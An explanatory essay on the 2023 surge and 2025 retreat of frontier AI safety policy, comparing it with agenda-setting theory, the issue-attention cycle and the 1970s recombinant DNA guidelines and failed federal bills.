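# Earlier expert-led surges of technology-risk policy, what outlasted them, and how far AI resembles them

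## What happened to AI safety policy in 2023, and why is it called an elite-driven surge?

AI safety policy is the body of laws, public institutions, standards and promises that governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. In 2023 the part about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) went from a specialist interest to a subject for presidents and prime ministers. By early 2025 much of that attention had gone. Both critics and sympathisers describe the episode as an elite-driven surge, meaning a few years of unusually high political attention that experts, officials, executives and funders started and sustained, with little organised public demand.

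The 2023 surge in AI safety policy is usually compared with the alarm over recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms in a laboratory) in the 1970s and the effort to govern nanotechnology in the 2000s, because in both cases experts and officials worked on rules for a new technology before it had caused any known disaster. A third comparison is with the American cap-and-trade bill of 2009–2010, which would have used tradable permits to limit greenhouse gas emissions. It is the standard American example of a failed insiders' campaign, though it did not concern a new technology. Attention to AI returned in 2026, and that June President Donald Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government early access to advanced models, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

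### From the open letters to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 the following March. On 22 March 2023 a non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. They argued that there was precedent, since society had already paused work such as human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous). No pause followed, but the signatories had also called for tracking large pools of computing power, independent audits and public money for safety research, among other measures, and governments took up some of these within the year.

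A second, one-sentence statement followed on 30 May. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The last three ran labs that the signatories of the March letter had wanted to stop, and they were now warning about the technology they were building. Meta's leaders did not sign.

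Next, on 21 July, the White House published *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of promises, not backed by law, from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a model. They would also develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

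President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October, had more force. Its central passage, section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model with possible military or criminal uses. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do harm. Until official testing guidance existed, the results had to cover whether a system could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

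The drafters used computing power to decide which models the reporting duty covered. Until Commerce set a better test, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute about industrial supply for national defence. These requirements were modest, since companies had to give the government information but didn't need anyone's permission to train or release a model. Because it was an executive order, the next president could cancel it with a signature.

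Two days later, on 1 and 2 November, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. They made soft commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies in their own ways, and meet again in 2024. The British government told the UK Parliament that it had also encouraged the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science.

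The summit also brought the first two AI safety institutes, neither of which could forbid a model's release. Britain turned a four-month-old task force into a permanent body that would test new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias to the loss of human control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In London, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American counterpart inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance that regulators could use, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023).

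### The veto, the revocation and Paris

The first serious attempt to go further in the United States came from California. State Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described it as a de facto national standard, because there was no federal law, and reported that the tech industry lobbied intensely to defeat it. The bill still passed the State Assembly by 49 votes to 15. Opinion on it did not divide along party lines. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) noted that Elon Musk supported it and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it.

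Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one might be doing something harmless, so the law could give people a false sense of security. The objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to the threshold in Biden's order. But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month. The veto is therefore weak evidence that politicians were losing interest in AI. It is better evidence that binding rules met more industry resistance than voluntary ones, since companies had been willing to make promises at the White House but the bill drew lobbying.

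Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as part of a general rescission of Biden's policies titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which the Congressional Research Service cites in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the AI order was item (ggg) on the list of rescissions. Its position so far down a long list suggests that Trump revoked it at least partly because it was Biden's.

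Three weeks later, in February 2025, the summit series that had started at Bletchley reached Paris, where the hosts called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Shivaram, 2025, NPR). He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, The Spectator).

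More than 60 nations, including China, signed a closing declaration that still called for AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy. The United States did not sign, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*. Washington had moved furthest from the safety agenda, but enthusiasm for regulation had weakened in Europe too. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended the EU's AI law and in the same speech promised to cut red tape. Altman, who had signed the extinction statement twenty months earlier, told a television interviewer in Paris that Europeans did not have to regulate more.

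### Three routes onto the agenda

Political scientists have had a stricter meaning for "elite-driven" since the 1970s, though the term can also be a lazy insult. *Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process* (Cobb, Ross and Ross, 1976) distinguishes the public agenda, the issues the general population is arguing about, from the formal agenda, the issues decision makers are considering. It describes three ways for an issue to reach the formal agenda.

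- **Outside initiative.** A group with little access to decision makers stirs up the public first, and pressure from the public forces the issue onto the formal agenda.
- **Mobilisation.** Political leaders put the issue on the formal agenda themselves and afterwards try to interest the public, because they need its support to carry the policy out.
- **Inside access.** Leaders, or people close to them, place the issue on the formal agenda directly and have no wish to involve the public at all.

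An elite-driven surge happens mainly through the second and third routes, mobilisation and inside access. The March 2023 letter appears to belong to the first route, since it was a public appeal with tens of thousands of signatures. The summit, which involved a prime minister and produced a declaration, looks more like mobilisation, and the private briefings before it were inside access. Real episodes usually combine routes, so the label depends on which one contributed most.

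The best evidence that safety advocates influenced policy through direct access to politicians is the record of who met whom. The researcher Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, traces both Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley summit to repeated meetings between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and prominent safety advocates. He gives a good explanation of why this worked. In 2023 politicians knew that they did not understand AI and badly wanted someone to explain it. The people best able to do so were often worried about AI, so politicians heard about the risks as they learned about the technology. Once they felt they knew the subject, they no longer valued this help as much. Leicht also says the AI safety movement chose to be an elite one. It grew out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good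 and that, by his account, made little attempt to reach the general public.

Leicht was arguing for a change of strategy, so he had reason to describe the old one starkly. Sunak also had his own motives, since his government openly wanted Britain to be seen as the world leader in the field. But events in the United States seem to have followed a similar pattern. Biden and Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris saw consumer, labour and civil rights leaders only in July, the month the companies announced their promises. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, likewise describes an "inside game" that advocates played from jobs in labs, governments and think tanks. There were street protests, but they were tiny. The director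 of one protest group, PauseAI US, said that people who really understood the issue tended not to like protesting.

It is harder to establish who funded the campaign over catastrophic risk. When Harris announced the American institute, she also announced that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. This is the clearest funding figure on the public record, and it is elite money. But the foundations meant it for democracy, workers' interests, transparency and international rules, so we can infer little from it about who paid for the campaign.

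### What the polls measured

The main argument against calling the surge elite-driven is that ordinary people were already worried. When the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, it cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The Center did not name the pollster, so the exact number is uncertain, but it suggests that the worry was common. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found in 2023 that 62 percent of people would feel more comfortable with the technology if laws and regulation covered it. In its next survey, two years later, the figure was 72 percent.

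One study suggests that the public can lead politicians on AI. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million Twitter messages on AI with messages from members of the two Congresses that sat from 2017 to early 2021, and used time-series models to see whose attention moved first. The public's attention moved first, but only when people discussed the economic side of AI, not its ethics. Twitter users are not a representative sample of the public, and the data end two years before the surge. The finding is some evidence against a purely elite account of AI policy in general, but it gives little support to the idea that the public pushed safety onto the agenda in 2023.

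The polls have a different weakness: agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. The pollster brings up the subject, reads out the options and writes down the answer. In an election, people have to weigh AI against their rent, health care and food prices, and then act on the result. Suppose that 70 of every 100 voters favour compulsory safety tests for AI models and 30 oppose them. Suppose also that only one of the 70 cares enough to switch parties over the issue, while two of the 30 do because their jobs or investments depend on AI companies. A politician who sided with the majority would then lose votes overall.

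Pollsters try to measure this by asking people which issues matter most to them. Leicht writes that AI safety did not appear in the answers at all, and that even related concerns such as terrorism did not score particularly high. He gives no figures, though much of the argument depends on this claim. Politicians' behaviour is consistent with it, however. By his account, no notable Democrat campaigned on what Biden had done about AI, and the party barely reacted when Vance disowned the word "safety" in Paris. Democrats would presumably have defended those policies more if they had expected to gain votes by doing so.

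On this evidence, the label is fair as long as it refers to who pushed for policy, not to who was worried. In Britain, support for regulation rose by ten points over the same two years in which governments became less interested in it. That fits this reading only loosely, because the sharpest retreat was in the United States.

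## What usually remains when political attention to a problem falls?

A government can lose interest in a problem and still keep funding the agency it set up to deal with it. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied what survives a drop in attention, mainly using American evidence. They have found that a good deal usually survives, though often in altered form.

### The issue-attention cycle

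The classic account is by the American economist Anthony Downs, who argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to most big domestic problems rises and falls in a regular pattern that has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad situation exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public does notice.
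2. Next comes "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", often after dramatic events such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967. People are frightened, but also confident that somebody can fix the problem fairly quickly.
3. People then realise what a real solution would cost, both in money and in sacrifices by large groups who benefit from things as they are. Cars cause a great deal of smog, for example, and millions of people like having cars.
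4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others are simply bored. By then a newer issue has usually reached the second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue sits in limbo, with occasional returns of interest.

Downs thought the fifth stage differed from the first because the government might have created new institutions, programmes and policies while people were paying attention. These "almost always persist", he wrote, and often have some effect. Problems that have been through the cycle therefore get more attention and effort, on average, than problems the public has never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the agency for President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. By 1972 poverty had faded as a public issue, but the OEO still existed and many of its programmes were doing well, though it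 had far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively.

Downs thought only some problems went through the cycle, generally those with three traits. Only a minority suffered from the problem, usually less than 15 percent of the population. Their suffering came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem was not exciting in itself, or no longer was, as when riots stopped filling the television news every night.

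A technology that has not yet caused a disaster has almost no victims, so it fits the first trait in an extreme form. It usually fits the second too, since the people who create the risk expect to gain from their work. The five stages fit less well, because Downs was describing the general public. In an elite-driven surge, most of the public may never reach the second stage, and those who become alarmed and later move on are mainly officials.

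### Fifty years of federal bodies

Downs based his account on his own observations and offered no statistics. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using the official directory of the US federal government. They recorded every creation, replacement and abolition of a federal body they could find between March 1933 and July 1982, 2,071 events in all, and sorted them by policy area and decade. They took these events as a sign of political attention because somebody has to decide to open or close an agency, while a budget can grow just because more people qualify for a benefit.

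Events in almost every policy area had a clear peak decade: the 1930s for agriculture and commerce, the 1940s for defence, the 1960s for welfare and transport, and the 1970s for energy and the environment. The clustering was strongest in environmental policy, where 67 percent of events fell in the 1970s, and weakest in natural resources, where the peak decade had 29 percent.

Peters and Hogwood then compared activity before and after the peak. They could not do this for areas that peaked in the 1930s, because they had no earlier data, or in the 1970s, because they had no later data. In the five areas they reported (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport), activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. They concluded, as Downs had, that activity falls from its peak but does not return to its old level.

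The 66 percent figure is less reliable than the general direction. Housing also peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five, and its events fell from a little over two a year before the peak to about one and a half a year after it. The "decades" are also unequal, since the 1930s column covers less than seven years and the 1970s column twelve and a half. Transport had slightly fewer events per year after its peak than before. The defence figures compare the years before the Second World War with the Cold War, when Washington had many new reasons to create defence agencies. Still, activity rose in most of the areas, and not only because the government closed or reorganised old bodies. It also tended to create new ones at a higher rate than before the peak.

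Peters and Hogwood also compared their data with 79 Gallup polls that had asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Federal activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, in the following decade in four, and earlier only in welfare. Activity has therefore usually come during or after a period of public worry, which makes an elite-driven surge unusual but not unheard of. When Peters and Hogwood counted only new bodies, activity peaked before public concern in economic policy, housing and welfare.

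### Maintenance, succession and termination

Peters and Hogwood distinguish three possible outcomes for a government body after the surge that produced it. In maintenance, the body continues the same task. In succession, the government replaces it with one or more new bodies that deal with similar problems or serve the same people. In termination, the government abolishes it without replacing it. The change from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was a succession.

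Succession is very common after a peak. In commerce, for example, it accounted for 38 percent of events in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s. One reason is that governments setting up many bodies in a short time make mistakes that they later have to fix. Sometimes officials can only develop a policy further by replacing the body that runs it, and sometimes a new government has different priorities. The debate is also easier the second time, because nobody has to establish again that the problem is the government's business, and there are now employees and clients with something to lose.

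*A Mission Without Precedent* (LaRochelle, 2023) uses archives to trace the history of the OEO, which includes all of this. Congress created the agency by statute in August 1964. The agency bypassed state and city governments by directly funding local anti-poverty organisations, called community action agencies, and it drew opposition almost at once. Through the 1960s Congress maintained the agency, giving it less money than it requested and local officials more say, but leaving its basic task unchanged.

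After taking office in 1969, President Richard Nixon moved the programmes of the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) one after another to other parts of the government. In January 1973 he announced that he would close what was left, and his acting director told the community action agencies to start winding down. The public hardly cared, but four of those agencies and the employees' unions sued. A federal judge ruled that the closure was illegal because Nixon had only proposed a budget without the OEO and Congress had not acted on it. A president can revoke an executive order, such as Biden's on AI, without Congress.

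In December 1974, Congress replaced the OEO with a weaker agency, the Community Services Administration. President Ronald Reagan's officials, who had learned from Nixon's failure, closed that agency on 30 September 1981. They waited until Congress had passed a law abolishing it, and the experienced administrator they chose to run the closure met the staff and helped them find other work.

This looks like termination, and LaRochelle treats it as the dismantling of an agency. But the same law also created a block grant, which is federal money given to the states, and an office in the Department of Health and Human Services to run it. Ninety percent of the grant had to go to organisations that kept the main features of the old community action agencies. On Peters and Hogwood's definition, that could count as a second succession. Downs's example therefore supports him only in part. The agency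 he named was gone within three years of his article, and its successor within ten, but federal money continued to reach the kind of local organisation that the original agency had been created to fund.

A count of organisations can also miss changes in what they do. At the end of 1973 the OEO still existed, so it would count as a survivor, but it had lost most of its programmes. Peters and Hogwood also mention the Army Corps of Engineers, which greatly changed its approach to the environment while its structure stayed much the same. Even a busy agency may not reduce the problem it was set up to address, and Peters and Hogwood could not measure this with their data.

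A more serious limit for this comparison is that the directory lists only bodies that the government created, so a surge of attention that produced no new body does not appear in the data. Even if nearly every body created at a peak survived, as Downs claimed, most surges could still have produced nothing that lasted.

### Bursts of attention and the people who defend the results

In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why governments build so many institutions in short bursts. Their explanation starts from the fact that people can attend to only a few aspects of a complicated issue at a time. Most of the time specialists handle a policy by routine, and a push in one direction provokes a push back, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Occasionally attention shifts to a different aspect of the issue and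 the pushes start to reinforce each other. Politicians talk about the problem, the public becomes more concerned, and politicians then have more reason to talk about it. In these periods governments create new institutions or rebuild old ones. When attention falls, the rules of those institutions still limit who can take part in decisions, which can keep policy steady for decades.

The institutions that remain may not serve the people who were worried about the problem. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their best-known book, Baumgartner and Jones distinguish waves of enthusiasm from waves of criticism. They argue that during a wave of enthusiasm, an industry and sympathetic officials can build arrangements that protect the industry. Nuclear power went through both kinds of wave. In 1955 Americans expected it to produce electricity "too cheap to meter", but two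 decades later the public thought it was dangerous, and the arrangements that had supported it were breaking down. Baumgartner and Jones are therefore less confident than Downs that institutions survive, because in their account even powerful arrangements last for decades and then end.

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the old alliance of interests around a policy and change the politics of the subject. *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, a later article by Patashnik and Zelizer, contrasts two American reforms. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the abolition of the board that had shielded them from competition, and deregulation lasted. In 1986 Congress removed many tax loopholes but left the procedures for passing tax bills unchanged, and the loopholes returned after lobbying resumed.

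To last, a reform also needs people who will defend it. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate help on about a dozen struggling cities. To win votes, its supporters extended eligibility to 227 congressional districts without increasing total funding. Each place then got so little that nobody fought for the programme, and within a few years the government had merged it into another one. Delaying benefits can also weaken support. The Social Security Act of 1935 imposed a new tax on workers from 1937 but put off pensions until 1942. Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940 because it saw that the scheme was losing support. Patashnik and Zelizer add that a law is more vulnerable if it passed narrowly.

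These findings are awkward for anyone who wants to regulate a technology before it does harm. A successful safety rule prevents accidents, so its benefits are spread across people who will never know they were spared, while its opponents know exactly what it costs them. Such policies can still last, and Patashnik and Zelizer cite the Clean Air Act as a law with widely spread benefits that did. In their view, such laws usually survive because they change institutions in favour of the general interest, or because they provide money or work to a smaller group that then defends them. The community action agencies and the unions were that group for the OEO in 1973, and inspectors, testing laboratories or researchers with grants might be that group for a safety rule.

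Governments rarely abolish programmes outright. Patashnik and Zelizer report an estimate that a US federal spending programme has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, which would mean that roughly nine in ten last at least ten years. The risk is higher when the party balance in Congress has changed since the programme began. But the estimate is for programmes with a law and a budget, and much of what governments did about AI in 2023 had neither.

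### Judging what a surge leaves behind

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that policy analysts usually ask whether a proposal can pass but rarely whether it will build support afterwards. We can also ask the second question about a surge once it is over. Here, a legacy is a law, body, budget, standard, network or habit that people created during a surge and that remains active after attention has fallen. To identify a legacy, we need to answer four questions.

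- What did people create while attention was high? The answer may be nothing, or a set of promises.
- On what legal footing does it stand? A statute is harder to undo than an executive order or a voluntary promise.
- Who benefits from it, and would they notice and object if it went?
- What does it still do? An agency that has kept its name and lost its staff, its money or its original task has survived only on paper, while a safety habit may continue in laboratories long after the committee that introduced it has closed.

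## Why did the recombinant DNA alarm of the 1970s produce guidelines but no federal law?

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, issued safety rules for recombinant DNA. Its director did not need congressional approval, because he was only setting conditions for people who took NIH money. Covering everyone else required a law. Members of Congress introduced about sixteen bills, and for a while nearly everyone involved expected one to pass, but none did.

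### From one experiment to any DNA

The alarm began in 1971 with a plan for an experiment at Stanford University. The biochemist Paul Berg and a graduate student, Janet Mertz, wanted to join the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters. Millions of people had already received it by accident in polio vaccine, apparently without harm, but nobody knew what its genes might do inside a gut bacterium.

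Mertz described the plan at a summer course that June, and Robert Pollack, a scientist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and by the autumn had put off the step that involved *E. coli*, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson pieced together the early years from tapes, archives and interviews, but he became director of the NIH in 1975 and was a leading participant in what came later, and he had a reputation to defend.

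Scientists had worried mainly about tumour viruses, but their concern broadened once it became easy to combine DNA. In 1972 researchers discovered that an enzyme called EcoRI left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, so any two pieces cut with it would join. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used the enzyme to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. When Boyer described the work in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, an informal summer meeting for leading researchers, somebody said excitedly that now they could combine any DNA.

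On the last morning the participants voted to publish their letter and to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. They feared hybrids that would behave unpredictably and might harm laboratory workers or the public. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists the specific fears of the time, including gut bacteria that cause cancer, drug-resistant microbes and new plant diseases. These were all guesses, and the only way to check many of them was to do the experiments.

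### The pause and Asilomar

The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974. In July they published a letter asking scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One was making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

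Scientists kept to the pause, unlike the AI labs in 2023. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, found no known violation. It helped that the field was small and that the people asking for the pause did the research themselves. Grace quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky's remark that the list of signatories "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". It also helped that the signatories wanted a fairly short delay in a few kinds of work, with a meeting already planned to decide what should happen next.

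That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg had the final say over the guest list. Sixteen reporters also attended, after promising to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

For three days the participants argued over which experiments were dangerous, usually without the evidence to settle it. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted one solution, designing bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence and liability, and said the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the rules themselves.

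The organisers wrote a statement that night, and the next morning the conference approved it with only four or five people opposed. Two of them were the Nobel laureates Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, though Watson had signed the letter asking for the pause. Within a day of the vote, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

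This was a clear case of policy made by insiders. *Germ Line Gene Editing*, a law journal article, quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists were making public policy and "were making it in private". Some scientists agreed with him. Science for the People, an activist group whose members included working geneticists, had sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it.

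### How the rules worked

The RAC spent most of 1975 turning the Asilomar statement into detailed rules. In December its chairman told Fredrickson that the committee had agreed, but Fredrickson wanted a public hearing before the rules were issued. The hearing was held in February 1976, and the NIH Guidelines appeared on 23 June.

The Guidelines required stricter physical and biological containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Physical containment, which kept organisms from escaping, had four levels. P-1 meant ordinary laboratory precautions, P-3 meant air locks, restricted entry and cabinets with a curtain of flowing air, and P-4 was close to what the army had used for germ warfare. Biological containment, which ensured that an escaped organism would die, relied on weakened microbes, such as a variety of *E. coli* that Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama designed to multiply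 only under special laboratory conditions. The Guidelines also banned a few experiments outright.

The Guidelines classed the kind of experiment that Berg had given up, which used DNA from an animal tumour virus, as P-4 work. The researcher would have to use a sealed laboratory with airlocks, handle the material through gloves attached to a closed cabinet, and shower afterwards. For certain higher-risk experiments, the rules also required weakened microbes that would probably not survive long if they escaped. A researcher who only wanted to put harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli* could do it at P-1, in an ordinary laboratory.

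TIME's 1977 report *Doomsday* described one of the first P-4 laboratories, a white trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH grounds. It was still not quite ready nearly a year after the rules came out, so a P-4 classification must have amounted to a ban for most researchers.

The weak point was the initial estimate of the danger. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, the NIH director, describes the RAC's achievement as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He also admits that the committee should have consulted more experts on infectious disease, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could start an epidemic. The NIH had also forgotten to include a procedure for revising the rules, although everyone expected them to change.

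### Cambridge and the activists

While the NIH was finishing its rules, Harvard's plan to do recombinant DNA research became a political issue in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two Harvard biologists who opposed the research, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, encouraged the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, to take up the issue. Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years, warned that something could crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein".

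In the summer of 1976 the city council held public hearings, where Maxine Singer, who had co-chaired the 1973 Gordon Conference, defended the research and Wald, Hubbard and the MIT biologist Jonathan King criticised it. At the council's request, Harvard and MIT agreed to stop P-3 work for three months, and the council later extended the moratorium by four months. It also appointed an eight-member citizens' board to study the question.

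After months of work, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and passed an ordinance only slightly stricter than the federal rules. A group of citizens, given time to learn the subject, had reached nearly the same answer as the experts before most of the reassuring evidence appeared. An observer could reasonably have concluded that local democracy posed little threat to science.

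Many scientists concluded the opposite. *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's report for Harvard's student newspaper, describes professors there who bitterly resented the lost months. In spring 1977 a California group made a discovery that members of one Harvard laboratory thought they could have pursued themselves. Ann Arbor, San Diego, New York and other places had also held hearings, and researchers imagined different rules in every university town.

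National groups also joined in. The Environmental Defense Fund asked the government to regulate the research in November 1976. In March 1977, protesters at a National Academy forum on the subject in Washington sang "We shall not be cloned" to the tune of "We Shall Overcome". That May, Friends of the Earth sued to stop all of the research.

The surge was no longer purely elite, since a mayor, a city council and several campaigning organisations now had a say, and none of them had been at Asilomar. But Wald, Hubbard, King and the geneticists of Science for the People were scientists at leading universities, and much of the public argument was still between groups of professors. The public contributed mainly at the local level, where a few hundred people at a hearing could influence a decision.

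### Sixteen bills and no law

A company that paid for its own research could ignore the Guidelines. A committee of federal agencies under Fredrickson looked for an existing law that would close this gap. In *An Overview of the Role of NIH and Other Federal Agencies*, Fredrickson (1977) told the Academy's forum that no combination of laws clearly covered all the research. The law on toxic substances exempted small quantities used for research, and the workplace safety law did not cover the self-employed. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act covered only diseases that people can catch, so using it meant assuming that recombinant DNA could cause one.

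Many scientists therefore wanted a federal law, or at least preferred one to differing local rules. Norton Zinder, who had helped write the 1974 letter, told the forum he was surprised to find himself supporting federal legislation, but he thought different rules in different cities would bring chaos. Cook-Deegan writes that people were by then debating what the law would say, not whether there would be one. He counts two bills before Congress at the time of the forum and fourteen more over the next few years. Fredrickson's figure of twelve covers only the Congress of 1977–1978.

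Two bills dominated the debate in Congress. Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's proposal in the Senate on 1 April 1977 and then rewrote it radically. His version would have set up a national commission with the power to license research and send inspectors. The president would have chosen its eleven members, six of whom had to be people who had never worked professionally in biological research.

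Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat who chaired the health subcommittee, introduced the House bill. It left regulation to the secretary of health, education and welfare, whose department included the NIH, advised by a committee of seventeen. In *Legislating the Laboratories*, a *New York Times* article that summer, Sullivan called the House version "lower key". Still, one of the two bills allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day and the other allowed fines of up to $50,000.

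These bills were more alike than they looked. Zimmerman, a member of the House committee's staff, notes in the background paper *The Recombinant DNA Act* that nobody proposed safety standards other than the NIH Guidelines. Both bills would have applied those guidelines to industry. The dispute was over who would enforce them and whether a state or city could set stricter rules.

The hardest point to settle was preemption, or whether a federal law should override stricter local rules. Kennedy and environmental groups thought communities should be free to set tougher standards, while the universities wanted one national standard. The House bill would have allowed a stricter local rule only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment.

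Harvard cared most about preemption. Harvard and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, a group that sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 institutions and hired a lobbyist. When an amendment weakened the preemption clause in Rogers's bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Chira reports that Harley Staggers, a senior House Democrat, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill. Congressional staff found procedural mistakes in that bill, and Rogers produced another version that restored the strong clause.

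Other scientists wanted no law at all. In the summer of 1977, at the same series of Gordon Conferences where the public alarm had started four years earlier, 137 specialists in DNA and related molecules signed a protest against the proposed legislation. At another of the meetings, 140 of the 164 biologists present signed a second protest. They wrote that nobody had found any sign of actual danger, and that regulation could deprive society of advances in medicine and farming. Some critics of the bills compared them with Stalin's suppression of genetics. Sullivan found the comparison unconvincing because Congress was trying to decide what was safe, not what was true.

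Kennedy had retreated by October, which The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credited to the scientists' campaign. In an embarrassment for the scientists, *Science* had reported on 30 September that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the Guidelines earlier in the year. They had copied the rat gene for insulin using the plasmid pBR322, which the RAC had provisionally approved but Fredrickson had not yet certified. The breach seems to have started as a misunderstanding, and the laboratory destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. But its directors had announced their success to the press in May without mentioning any of this. The Senate held hearings in November.

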